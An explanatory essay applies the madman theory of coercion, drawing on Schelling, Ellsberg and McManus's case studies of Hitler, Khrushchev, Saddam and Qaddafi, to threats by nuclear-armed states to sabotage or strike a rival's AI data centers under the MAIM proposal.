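# The madman theory and threats to strike a rival's AI facilities

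## Why threats to strike a rival's AI facilities are hard to believe

The madman theory, from the study of international relations, holds that a leader whom other governments think irrational can coerce them more easily, because they will believe threats that no sensible leader would carry out. Richard Nixon tried it as US president in 1969, and Donald Trump's conduct in 2025 and 2026 has renewed interest in it. In the same two years, strategists have debated a new kind of threat, which is to attack the data centers where a rival country trains its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such a threat is hard to believe when the rival has nuclear weapons, and the madman theory offers one possible way to make it believable.

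The motive for such threats is fear of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at almost every intellectual task. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that a company with some 200 researchers might one day run 100,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research, each working at a hundred times human speed. The company's host country could then leap ahead in weapons as well as software. Hendrycks's examples are a missile defense good enough to blunt a nuclear counterattack, and sensors that could find submarines carrying nuclear missiles anywhere in the oceans. Rivals would have reason to fear the project even if nobody meant them harm, since several of the most cited AI researchers think its makers might lose control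 of the AI.

### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, predicts that any major power would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. Governments that understood this would hesitate to make such a bid. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. An accompanying essay in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes a scenario in which Beijing is on the brink of building an AI that can improve itself and Washington threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centers to stop it. Beijing or Moscow could be expected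 to treat an American project the same way.

The possible attacks range from the nearly invisible to open war. Spies learn what a rival is building, and saboteurs quietly spoil its training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. If that fails, a state can turn to cyberattacks that it makes little effort to hide. Next come kinetic attacks, which are physical strikes with missiles or bombs, and then wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat the kinetic strike as a last resort. In the interview, Hendrycks called it extremely escalatory and "pretty needless", because an attacker could instead disable the power plant that feeds the data center. The three say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist between the major powers and asking how to keep it stable, and they deny advocating attacks on anyone.

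Their answer comes with conditions. Each side should tell the other clearly how its responses would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Data centers should be far from cities to limit civilian deaths, the same reason nuclear planners came to prefer military bases as targets. Governments should accept inspections and avoid armoring their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, added detail about the red line, the activity that would trigger sabotage. Their example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. They do not think every red line has to be exact, and they note that American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack on the power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response.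 But the whole scheme depends on governments that weigh costs and can read one another's intentions.

### Coercion, credibility and assurance

Suppose state A discovers a training run in state B and fears it will produce superintelligence. A threatens to destroy the data center unless B halts the run. Both states have nuclear weapons.

A is attempting coercion, which means getting another state to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening harm. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted coercion with brute force. If A bombed the data center without first making a threat, that would be brute force, and the outcome would depend only on A's missiles and B's air defenses. A threat works only if B decides to comply. Schelling wrote in the book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that the power to hurt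 is "most successful when held in reserve".

*How Much for the Pen*, a podcast episode from the US Army War College's War Room, explains the two forms of coercion. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop another state from starting something, and compellence is a threat meant to make it stop or undo something it has already started. If A had made its threat before the run began, it would have been trying to deter B, but now it has to compel B. MAIM involves both, because a standing warning works as deterrence only until a state ignores it, and after that the state that issued it has to compel.

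Whether B gives in depends first on credibility, meaning how likely B thinks A is to carry out the threat if B refuses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, divides credibility into two parts in *Refining MAIM* (2025). B must believe that A can carry out the attack and that A is willing to do so despite the harm to itself.

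B also needs an assurance, often unspoken, that A will not attack anyway once B has complied. Without it, B gains nothing by halting. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that a successful coercer must make the threat and the assurance credible at the same time. The think tank Defense Priorities warns that a state facing an unconditional threat may feel driven to do what its opponent wanted to prevent. According to Brown University's summary of *The Art of Coercion*, a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, often because the target expects punishment whatever it does.

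Some simple algebra puts the two ideas together. Let V be the value to B of finishing the run, and L the value of what a strike would destroy besides the run itself: the buildings, the chips, the staff. Let p be the credibility of A's threat, and q the probability, in B's eyes, that A will strike even if B complies. If B carries on, it can expect (1 − p)V − pL. If it halts, it can expect −qL. Halting is the better choice when

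p(V + L) > V + qL.

If the run is worth three times as much to B as the installation, and B fully trusts A not to strike after it complies (q = 0), A's threat works only if B thinks A is more than 75 percent likely to carry it out. If B sees a one-in-four chance of an attack even after complying, the threshold rises to just over 81 percent. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the war that might follow, but they show how credible A's threat must be when the prize is large. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would set V very high, which is one reason critics of MAIM doubt that it would deter a determined racer.

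### Covert sabotage and open strikes

Some attacks on an AI project raise less doubt about the attacker's will than others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategic scenarios, lists poisoning training data and interfering with a data center's power supply or with chip manufacturing among the possible methods. A could try any of these in secret, at modest cost, and deny it afterwards, so B would readily believe that A was willing. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and that military cyber units prepare attacks on it even when the stakes are low. The prospect of a ruined training run also discourages investment, whether or not anyone can identify the attacker.

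Secret attacks may achieve too little. Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that an attack small enough to hide is likely to have limited effects. Developers who notice that somebody has corrupted a training run can go back to the last clean copy and resume. MIRI compares such attacks to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Defenses may also improve. The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if leading AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable". So even if Hendrycks is right that nobody needs an open strike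 today, the option matters because it remains when quieter methods stop working, and because a demand to halt gets much of its force from the possibility of such a strike.

The attacker could not plausibly deny an open strike, because B would know within minutes who was responsible. Mueller thinks it safe to presume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, since US sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could carry it out.

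### Why B may doubt A

B's leaders can see that a strike would immediately expose A to a risk of war with a nuclear power, in return for protection from a harm that may be years away and may never come. The training run might fail, or produce a good model that falls well short of superintelligence. Even superintelligence might not bring the power that A fears. James Fearon, in another chapter of the Kreps and Brundage collection, argues that no AI will let a state safely invade or disarm a nuclear-armed opponent whose forces are well prepared. A's leaders may disagree with Fearon, and Mueller observes that what leaders believe about AI will matter more here than the truth. But B has to guess how firmly A's leaders hold their belief, and whether they would risk the destruction of their own cities because of it.

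A's threat is also hard to believe because A is threatening to fight abroad, over something B is doing inside its own borders. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling offered the rough rule that everyone expects a country to defend its own territory, while threats to fight abroad have to be made believable. French observers in the 1960s doubted that the United States would fire missiles at the Soviet Union for the sake of France. B's counter-threat, to hit back if its territory is bombed, is the kind everyone expects a country to carry out. B would not have to threaten all-out war either. Fearon notes that a nuclear state can answer coercion on a vital matter by raising the risk of nuclear use, or by using a few weapons at a time.

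A's threat is also hard to believe because A will be tempted to wait. Schelling thought the Soviets would always expect Washington to reconsider at the last moment and find a reason to give them "one more chance". A training run creates the same temptation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, and they count the delay as an advantage because it leaves time to intervene. But the delay also lets A put off intervening, since it could almost always gather more intelligence or try diplomacy for another week, and B can see that. Michael Mazarr of RAND, one of MAIM's critics, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack.

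A's threat could still be believable. Retaliation for a nuclear attack cannot bring back a lost city, but a strike on a data center might remove the danger that provoked it. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference when they describe MAIM as preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear program. If A's leaders believed that B's project threatened their country's survival and that bombing would end the project, self-interest might well lead them to strike, and they would not need to feign irrationality to convince B. They would have to hold both beliefs strongly, though, because if a strike delayed B by only six months, A would be at war and B would still build superintelligence later.

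Strategists have conventional ways to make a doubtful threat more believable. Schelling preferred giving up one's own freedom to retreat, as a general does by burning the bridge behind the army. Similarly, a president can make a public commitment that would be humiliating to abandon. Mueller is lukewarm about such methods. Leaders like to keep their options open, an opponent can infer from a precise red line how close it can safely come, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have repeatedly declined to carry out threats of this kind.

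Under the madman theory, a threat becomes more believable when B changes its view of A's leader. If B thinks that the leader cares far less than other leaders about the losses a war would bring, or is too erratic to be guided by them, B can no longer dismiss the threat because carrying it out would be foolish. Schelling accepted the premise, writing that it "does not always help" to seem fully rational and in control of oneself. But he did not want Washington to rely on looking impetuous, because a government that has to look responsible cannot keep that up forever.

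A reputation for irrationality might not make B more likely to stop the run. It might raise p, B's estimate of the chance of a strike if the run continues, but it could also raise q, B's estimate of the chance of a strike even after the run has stopped.

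## How seeming irrational can make a threat believable

Machiavelli wrote in the *Discourses on Livy* (about 1517) that "at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness". Accounts of the madman theory often begin with this line, although Machiavelli's example, Lucius Junius Brutus, wanted to look harmless. He played the fool so that the king of Rome would leave him alone until he had a chance to overthrow the monarchy. Examples of rulers who wanted to look dangerous are older. The historian Jeffrey Kimball, in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, quotes a Hittite king of the second millennium BCE who warned a hostage-taker, "I will come and destroy you along with your land." Kimball thinks that political and military leaders invented the strategy. American strategists of the late 1950s explained why it might succeed, and Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas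 Schelling gave the fullest explanations.

### Ellsberg's two kinds of madness

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a public lecture given in Boston in 1959, reduced coercion to a game in which each side has two choices. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so most threats are somewhat implausible at first. Ellsberg wrote that the threatener can make a threat more believable by binding itself irrevocably, staking something it would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appearing irrational.

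Burning a bridge or making a public vow changes the consequences that A, the state making the threat, would face if it backed down. Appearing irrational doesn't change those consequences, only what B, the target, believes about A's leader.

Ellsberg took up that last remedy in another lecture of the series, "The Political Uses of Madness". The political scientist Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), calls this lecture the first and most complete statement of the idea. Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who demands a concession and threatens a war that would ruin both sides. The blackmailer is more likely to succeed if "convincingly mad", and Ellsberg described two ways to appear so.

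A blackmailer can seem irrational in two ways. The first is by being unpredictable, so that the victim comes to think the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". If war would be terrible enough and the concession is small, a 1% chance of war may be reason enough to give in. The second is by having abnormal payoffs. The blackmailer can be "perfectly predictable, consistent, rational", but act on values the victim would not have expected. A leader might be indifferent to the costs of war, for example, or regard anything short of total victory as worthless. Economists would call that leader rational, though most other people would not. McManus later built a fuller classification of perceived madness on this distinction.

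Unpredictability has a drawback that abnormal payoffs do not share, which is that an unpredictable leader might also do nothing. In 1957, long before he served Nixon, Henry Kissinger warned in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* that American ambiguity about when the country would fight might "give rise to the notion that we do not intend to resist at all" (quoted in Kimball).

Ellsberg was not recommending any of this. In a letter to the Harvard *Crimson* that spring, he complained that the newspaper had made his lectures sound like commentary on the news. He wrote that all six were abstract analysis and that he had drawn no policy implications for the Berlin crisis then under way. Nearly sixty years later, he wrote in a memoir that he had never expected the strategy to appeal to an American leader, or thought it "remotely advisable under any circumstances". He told McManus by email that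 he had meant to warn Americans about how their adversaries might behave. He also doubted that Nixon had got the idea from him.

### Schelling's paradox

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts. He thought of rationality as a set of separate abilities: holding consistent values, calculating correctly, taking in messages and controlling one's own agents. Losing any one of these can be an advantage. If a man breaks the hand he signs checks with, nobody can extort a check from him. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes cultivate a careless attitude to injury, and get their way by threatening to cut a vein.

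The staff believe the patients' threats, and cannot deter the patients by threatening punishment. Both effects would matter to a state threatening a data center. B doubts A's threat largely because B has promised to hit back and assumes that A's leader has understood the promise and will weigh it. If the leader seems unable to take it in, B loses its main reason for doubt. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recalled a dispute over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in the early 1950s. British and American diplomats warned Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, that his obstinacy would do his country irreparable damage, but they apparently could not tell whether he even understood them.

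Schelling took his best illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who makes explosives for London anarchists walks safely past policemen who know who he is. He carries a charge in his jacket and keeps one hand on the detonator, and the police believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. The chemist explains that the means to make himself deadly would not protect him on their own: "What is effective is the belief those people have in my will." Schelling remarked that one could call him a fanatic, a faker or a shrewd diplomatist, and the police have no safe way to find out which he is.

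Schelling had other reasons for not wanting the United States to copy the chemist. Becoming fanatical or impetuous would be "a high price to pay" for convincing threats, and Americans would have to "substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity". He had in mind a 1959 meeting where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin. Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated the word "automatically" in chorus. A French general, Pierre Gallois, admired this as shrewd deterrence. Schelling thought that a country spending 50 billion dollars a year on defense could afford threats that did not depend on guessing a president's temper.

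Schelling did concede that such displays can work. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that a single nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere would bring "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. The threat contradicted Kennedy's policy of proportionate response and was easier to carry out on impulse than after reflection, but Schelling still judged it "not entirely incredible". He also noticed that a cautious government can make a threat more believable by relying on someone more impulsive to carry it out. Some strategists had proposed giving nuclear weapons to German troops because they thought the Germans would be less reluctant than the Americans to use them, and that Moscow knew this.

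Madness is easy to confuse with two other ways of making a threat uncertain. A classroom puzzle of Schelling's, which the History News Network essay recounts as the journalist Michael Kinsley remembered it, helps to separate them. Two people are chained together at the edge of a cliff, and whoever holds out longer wins a prize. One of them could vow to jump if a die comes up six, which is deliberate randomness and requires no madness. The same person could also dance closer and closer to the edge, so that both might fall without either choosing to, as two governments might slide from a limited war into a general one. A madman instead persuades the other person that he would jump on purpose.

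### The target's calculation

To see how much madness a threat needs, assume for now that B trusts A to hold its fire once B has stopped its training run, which sets q in the earlier inequality to zero. Let C be what stopping costs B, namely the value of the run, and D what a strike would cost it, namely the run and the installation together. B should then stop when

pD > C.

In words, B complies when the probability of a strike, times the cost of a strike, exceeds the cost of complying.

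The madman theory is about where p comes from. B does not know which kind of leader it faces. Let m be the probability that B gives to A's leader being mad, x the probability that an ordinary leader would strike if B carried on, and y the probability that a mad one would. Then

p = (1 − m)x + my.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that stopping costs B 20 and a strike would cost it 100. An ordinary leader would strike a defiant B with probability 0.02, and a mad one with probability 0.90. If B is certain that the leader is ordinary, carrying on has an expected cost of 2, far less than 20, and B ignores the threat. If B gives probability m to madness, the expected cost is 2(1 − m) + 90m, or 2 + 88m, and B complies when

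2 + 88m > 20.

So B stops only if m exceeds 18/88, or about 0.20. At m = 0.10, B expects to lose 10.8 by carrying on, so it carries on. At m = 0.25, it expects to lose 24 and stops, even though it thinks the leader is three times as likely to be sane as mad. A therefore only has to convince B to take seriously the possibility that A's leader is mad.

The threshold rises steeply with the size of the demand. If the run is worth three times as much to B as the installation, B loses 75 on the same scale by stopping, and m has to exceed 0.83. If B would lose more than 90 by stopping, no reputation for madness is enough, because B would carry on even if it were sure that the leader was mad. Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer does even worse when the demand is large. A one percent chance of a strike would make B stop only if B would lose more than a hundred times as much from the strike as from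 stopping. That might be true when the threat is nuclear war and the demand is a minor concession, but it is hard to imagine when the threat is a raid on a data center and the demand is to give up superintelligence.

A reputation for madness also helps only with threats that B would doubt if they came from a sane leader. Suppose A threatens to defend its own territory, and B is 95 percent sure that any sane leader would do it. Then x is higher than y, and each increase in m makes the threat slightly less believable. If A seems mad because it behaves erratically, y could be much lower than 0.90 and the threat would lose more credibility, which is roughly what worried Kissinger.

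### Why a sane leader might want to look mad

Bombing the data center after B has refused may be foolish for A. But A can still benefit if B believes A would do it, because if B then stops, A gets what it wanted without bombing anything. In the invented example, a sane leader whom B thinks 25 percent likely to be mad wins the concession, even though that leader would have been only 2 percent likely to strike. A leader who weighs consequences carefully can therefore rationally choose to look like someone who does not. Schelling went further and wrote that "it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". He meant that people can sensibly want to disable their own judgment in advance, as when they put their assets out of reach before a blackmailer calls.

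A leader who only pretends to have lost control can still back down if B calls the bluff, though doing so exposes the pretense. One who has really given up control cannot back down, so if B defies the threat, A ends up in the war it was hoping to avoid.

Either way, the method works only if the opponent is sane. When Schelling imagined the United States threatening the Soviet Union with general war over every minor infraction, his condition was that Soviet leaders understood their own interests and would not sacrifice their country out of stubbornness. If B's leaders are stubborn enough, they may refuse A's demands even when they fully believe its threat.

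### When the target expects pretense

So far m has been taken as given. But B can work out that a sane leader gains by looking mad, and it should discount wild behavior accordingly. Suppose B initially gives A's leader a 5 percent chance of being mad, and A then issues a reckless threat that every mad leader would make. If one sane leader in ten would make the same threat for effect, B should raise its estimate to about 34 percent, well above the 20 percent needed in the example. If half of all sane leaders would make it, B's estimate rises only to about 10 percent, and B carries on. These figures are also invented, but they show that the threat becomes less believable as more sane leaders are willing to make it, and more of them will be willing if it works well.

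Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, worked out where this process settles. In their simplest model, A either attacks B or leaves it in peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. A sane leader of A prefers an armistice to total war, and peace to either. B prefers an armistice to surrender, and surrender to total war. When each side knows the other is sane, A does not attack, because B would retaliate and A would have to settle for an armistice.

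Now suppose B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that A's leader is crazy. In the model, a crazy leader always attacks and always answers retaliation with total war. If sane leaders never attacked, any attack would have to come from a crazy one. B would surrender at once, so a sane leader could win easily by attacking. If sane leaders always attacked, B would learn nothing from an attack. It would still think A's leader was 99 percent likely to be sane and would retaliate, so a sane leader would do better to keep the peace. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which sane leaders sometimes attack and B sometimes retaliates.

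How often sane leaders attack depends on how much B gets from an armistice. On a scale where surrender is worth 1 to B and total war is worth 0, Acharya and Grillo set the armistice at 1.1, so B gains little by fighting back. Sane leaders then attack about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, an attack raises B's estimate of the chance that it faces a crazy leader from 1 percent to about 9 percent, the level at which B is indifferent between surrendering and retaliating. B retaliates about 91 percent of the time. War breaks out in about one case out of ten, whereas there would be none if everybody were known to be sane. In more than 90 percent of those wars, both leaders are sane.

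In this example, the sane leader who pretends to be mad gains nothing on average. Some attacks lead to a surrender, and others lead to a fight that ends in a disappointing armistice. B retaliates just often enough that attacking is worth no more to A than peace.

In the full model, either leader may be crazy, and B can make A an offer after an attack. Acharya and Grillo find two opposing motives. A leader acts crazy to get a better settlement, which they call the reputation motive, and makes aggressive demands to discourage the other side from acting crazy too often, which they call the defense motive. When both leaders are very likely to be sane, both pretend some of the time and neither gains. Both would do better if they could commit to pretending less, but neither would believe the other's promise to do so. When one leader already has a strong reputation for being crazy and the other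 does not, the leader with the reputation gains by always acting crazy, and a sane opponent offers a concession to settle early. If the opponent is too likely to be crazy, however, a sane leader keeps the peace.

One assumption in the model that is especially relevant to coercion is that the crazy leader of A wants more than a fair share but will settle for an amount that B would rather hand over than fight about. Acharya and Grillo note that if the crazy leader demanded more than that, B would never offer it, and a sane leader would have no reason to imitate the crazy one.

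*A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) models bargainers whose feelings about conflict are sincere. Those feelings can differ from the material results of conflict, and bargainers who do well materially have more descendants. Over generations, selection can favor "irrationally tough" bargainers, who reject low offers even when fighting will leave them worse off.

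Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and a fight would leave each with 30. An ordinary bargainer accepts anything above 30, so an opponent who knows this offers 31. A tough bargainer refuses anything below 45. An opponent that recognizes this will offer 45, because keeping 55 is much better than fighting and getting 30. An opponent that doesn't recognize it will offer 31, the tough bargainer will refuse, and both will end up with 30. The figures are only illustrative, but Little and Zeitzoff found the same trade-off: tough bargainers get better deals but also have more wasteful conflicts.

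The two models support the basic claim of the madman theory by describing conditions in which irrationality, or the appearance of it, brings a better bargain. In both, war is also more likely than it would be if everyone were sane and knew it. Neither shows how common those conditions are between real governments. McManus objects that both models rely on narrow definitions of madness. Acharya and Grillo's crazy leader always takes the most aggressive option available, and Little and Zeitzoff's tough bargainer has a fixed dislike of low offers. Both are closer to Ellsberg's leader with abnormal payoffs than to his leader who might do anything, so the models offer little support for the idea that unpredictability itself helps.

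## Which kinds of perceived madness help

In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus responds to narrower definitions of madness with a broader one. She keeps Ellsberg's distinction between unpredictability and abnormal payoffs, and also asks whether a leader's madness concerns one matter or everything. She sorts leaders by how their opponents expect them to make decisions rather than by diagnosis, because an opponent who expects a leader to attack in a rage will react in much the same way whether the cause is bipolar disorder or poor impulse control.

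### The four types

One way to classify perceived madness is by whether a leader has extreme preferences or fails to weigh consequences. A leader with extreme preferences resembles Ellsberg's rational blackmailer with abnormal payoffs, though McManus also counts an unusual taste for risk as an extreme preference. A leader who fails to weigh consequences might order an attack because of anger, a mood or a delusion. Even rare lapses of this kind can worry an opponent.

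The other dimension is whether the madness is situational or dispositional. McManus calls madness situational when it is limited to certain issues or circumstances. For example, a leader might accept any losses to recover one historic province but be moderate about everything else, or might behave rationally until somebody defies them. A leader with dispositional madness always wants more, or lashes out without provocation. Combining the two dimensions gives four types, and McManus chose one historical case for each.

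| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59) |
| **Dispositional** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

McManus expects situational extreme preferences to help most. Suppose A's leader seems willing to accept any losses to stop one particular training run by B, but seems moderate about other matters. B then believes that A will strike if the run continues, and has little reason to fear that giving in will bring a second demand. B therefore stops the run unless it considers the run worth an attack.

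If A's leader is extreme about everything, the threat is just as believable, but B expects another demand after this one. Each concession would leave B weaker in a war it expects anyway, so it may prefer to fight now. B might still give way to gain time, but it has lost its main reason to comply.

A hot temper adds less credibility than an obsession, because nobody can be sure what an angry leader will do. In the earlier invented example, B loses 20 by stopping and would lose 100 in a strike. If a hot-tempered leader would strike with probability 0.30 after a refusal, and never after compliance, B expects to lose 30 by carrying on, so it stops. If B would lose 50 by stopping, it would defy this leader but give in to one who was certain to strike if it refused. McManus thinks some real opponents would likewise defy a risk of war but yield if refusing made war certain.

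Now suppose that the leader flies into rages without provocation, and that B sees a 0.25 chance of a strike even if it complies. If B stops, it gives up the run, worth 20, and still risks losing the installation, worth 80. Its expected loss is 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40, compared with 30 if it carries on. B therefore carries on, even though the threat is as believable as before.

### Hitler and the Sudetenland

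In September 1938 Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, complained that the fate of millions depended on one man who was "half mad", but after meeting Hitler he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". British officials thought Hitler reasoned from values they could not share. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, found those values so abnormal that argument seemed useless, and Chamberlain was certain that refusing the demand would mean war.

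Ellsberg told his Boston audience in 1959, according to The Harvard Crimson, that the decision to abandon Czechoslovakia depended on Hitler's determination to carry out his threats. McManus adds that the British had grounds to hope for peace if they gave in. Hitler assured Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he had no wish to rule other peoples. Chamberlain told his closest colleagues that he believed him. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, had written in March 1938 that Hitler's racial ambitions would not necessarily grow into a lust for international power. At the end of September, Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Sudetenland.

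Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win his colleagues' approval. McManus concedes this, but replies that Chamberlain would not have needed to exaggerate unless his colleagues cared whether Hitler's ambitions were limited. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), Ripsman and Levy argue instead that British leaders understood the Nazi menace, expected a war, and made concessions to delay it until Britain had rearmed. Other scholars disputed this account in Barros, Imlay and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2009). If Ripsman and Levy are right, Hitler's threat worked because the British believed it and were not ready to fight, and his promises of peace mattered much less than McManus thinks.

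Hitler's advantage lasted less than six months. In March 1939 German troops occupied the Czech lands, where most people were not German, and Chamberlain asked in a speech at Birmingham whether this was a step towards an attempt "to dominate the world by force". *The British War Blue Book*, a collection of official documents, includes his promise of 31 March to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence, and the mutual assistance agreement that followed in August. When Germany invaded Poland in September, Britain declared war. Hitler's threats were as believable as before, but the British now thought that his aims had no limit, so they saw nothing to gain by satisfying the next demand. A leader with unlimited aims has good reason to pretend to have only one obsession, and governments that remember Munich will be slower to believe the next leader who promises that a demand is the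 last.

### Khrushchev and Berlin

In November 1958 Khrushchev told the United States, Britain and France that in six months he would sign a treaty with East Germany ending their military access to West Berlin. Western officials did not think he would knowingly choose a ruinous war. Patrick Reilly, the British ambassador in Moscow, had called him "a normal human being, with a normal family life", and noted that he had lost a son in the Second World War.

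Khrushchev's temper worried them more. In 1956 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told the National Security Council that Khrushchev was drunk much of the time and quite capable of acting "without a calculation of the consequences". But McManus found no official who expected him to start a war on a whim, so she classes his madness as situational.

The British wanted to make concessions by recognizing East Germany and negotiating new terms of access. After Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, visited the Soviet Union in early 1959, Reilly warned that it would be hard to stay firm without provoking a "wild emotional reaction". President Eisenhower regretted that the United States had committed itself so strongly to West Berlin, but he thought backing down would gravely damage its reputation. He joined in discussions of military plans and accepted the risk, and in September 1959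 Khrushchev disavowed the ultimatum.

McManus concludes that a leader's temper can sway a less determined opponent but fail against a more determined one. The two governments may also have differed over how genuine Khrushchev's temper was. A State Department report of March 1959 described his mood swings as strategic, and Richard Nixon, then vice president, came back from Moscow that July thinking the volatility was an act. The Americans may therefore have stood firm partly because they doubted his temper was real, as well as because they were determined.

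McManus wrote in *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy* (Good Authority, 2022) that Khrushchev's reputation for madness faded because he did not follow his tirades with force. But she credits him with a partial success in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles and then made new demands, and this erratic behavior helped persuade President Kennedy to remove American missiles from Turkey, she wrote in *The Limits of the Madman Theory* (2025).

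### Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States forced Iraq to let United Nations inspectors dismantle its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Saddam obstructed the inspectors and forced them out in 1998. In a November 2002 profile, British defense intelligence judged him "by no means irrational", but also described him as a risk-taker who wanted to expand his power and modeled himself on past conquerors of Jerusalem. President George W. Bush called him a madman and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box".

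McManus argues that this reputation affected American policy in three ways. Officials found it easier to believe that Saddam was still developing weapons of mass destruction, because a man of unlimited ambition would want them. They doubted that the threat of retaliation would stop him from using such weapons. And a ruler who would always seek more power seemed bound to clash with the United States eventually, which gave them a reason for war that did not depend on the weapons. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that Bush was unwilling to risk a renewed war "on Saddam's terms". Saddam readmitted inspectors in late 2002, but the United States invaded the following March. The belief that his weapons programs were still active proved wrong.

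Much of McManus's evidence about Bush's officials comes from memoirs, in which they were defending a war they had already fought. People who want a war have a motive to call the enemy a madman, whether or not they believe it. Either way, a reputation for madness is dangerous to a leader, because advocates of war can use it to argue their case whatever he concedes. Observers can also disagree about which type of madman a leader is. Bill Clinton's administration had thought it could contain Saddam. Its intelligence analysts judged that he cared most about the survival of his regime, and noted that other countries had deterred him before. McManus therefore says that Clinton saw Saddam's extreme preferences as more situational than dispositional.

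Muammar al-Qaddafi of Libya sponsored terrorism and claimed the Gulf of Sidra as Libyan waters. Reagan called him the "mad dog of the Middle East". Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, repeated a rumor that an incurable venereal disease gave Qaddafi bouts of madness, and the CIA judged that nobody could control him. Reagan sent naval patrols into the gulf, which led to armed clashes. In April 1986, after the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, he ordered air strikes on Libya. He chose one of the targets himself, a barracks that contained a terrorist command center and Qaddafi's home. The White House had prepared a statement, in case Qaddafi died, calling his death "a fortunate by-product of our act of self-defense".

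McManus infers that the administration was trying to remove a man it did not expect to influence. Yet Reagan said publicly that the strikes would give Qaddafi "incentives and reasons" to change his behavior, which makes sense only if Qaddafi could weigh them. Qaddafi survived the raid, and in the early 2000s he renounced terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. He seems to have been more open to bargaining than Reagan's officials supposed. That does not undermine McManus's argument, which is about what opponents believe, but it means a reputation for madness can endanger a leader even when it is false. In 2011 the United States joined the military intervention that ended in Qaddafi's overthrow and death.

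### The limits of four cases

McManus calls her case studies a plausibility probe. She picked well-documented crises and leaders she already expected to fit each type, and she knew how every dispute had ended. The records can show that officials reasoned as she describes. Chamberlain argued about whether Hitler's aims had a limit, and Feith argued that a later war with Saddam was likely. But she studied only one leader of each type, so the cases cannot show how often any type succeeds. Her statistical study, *Crazy like a Fox?*, covers many more leaders and found that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence. All four men in the case studies were dictators, so the cases cannot show whether an elected leader can acquire the useful kind of reputation.

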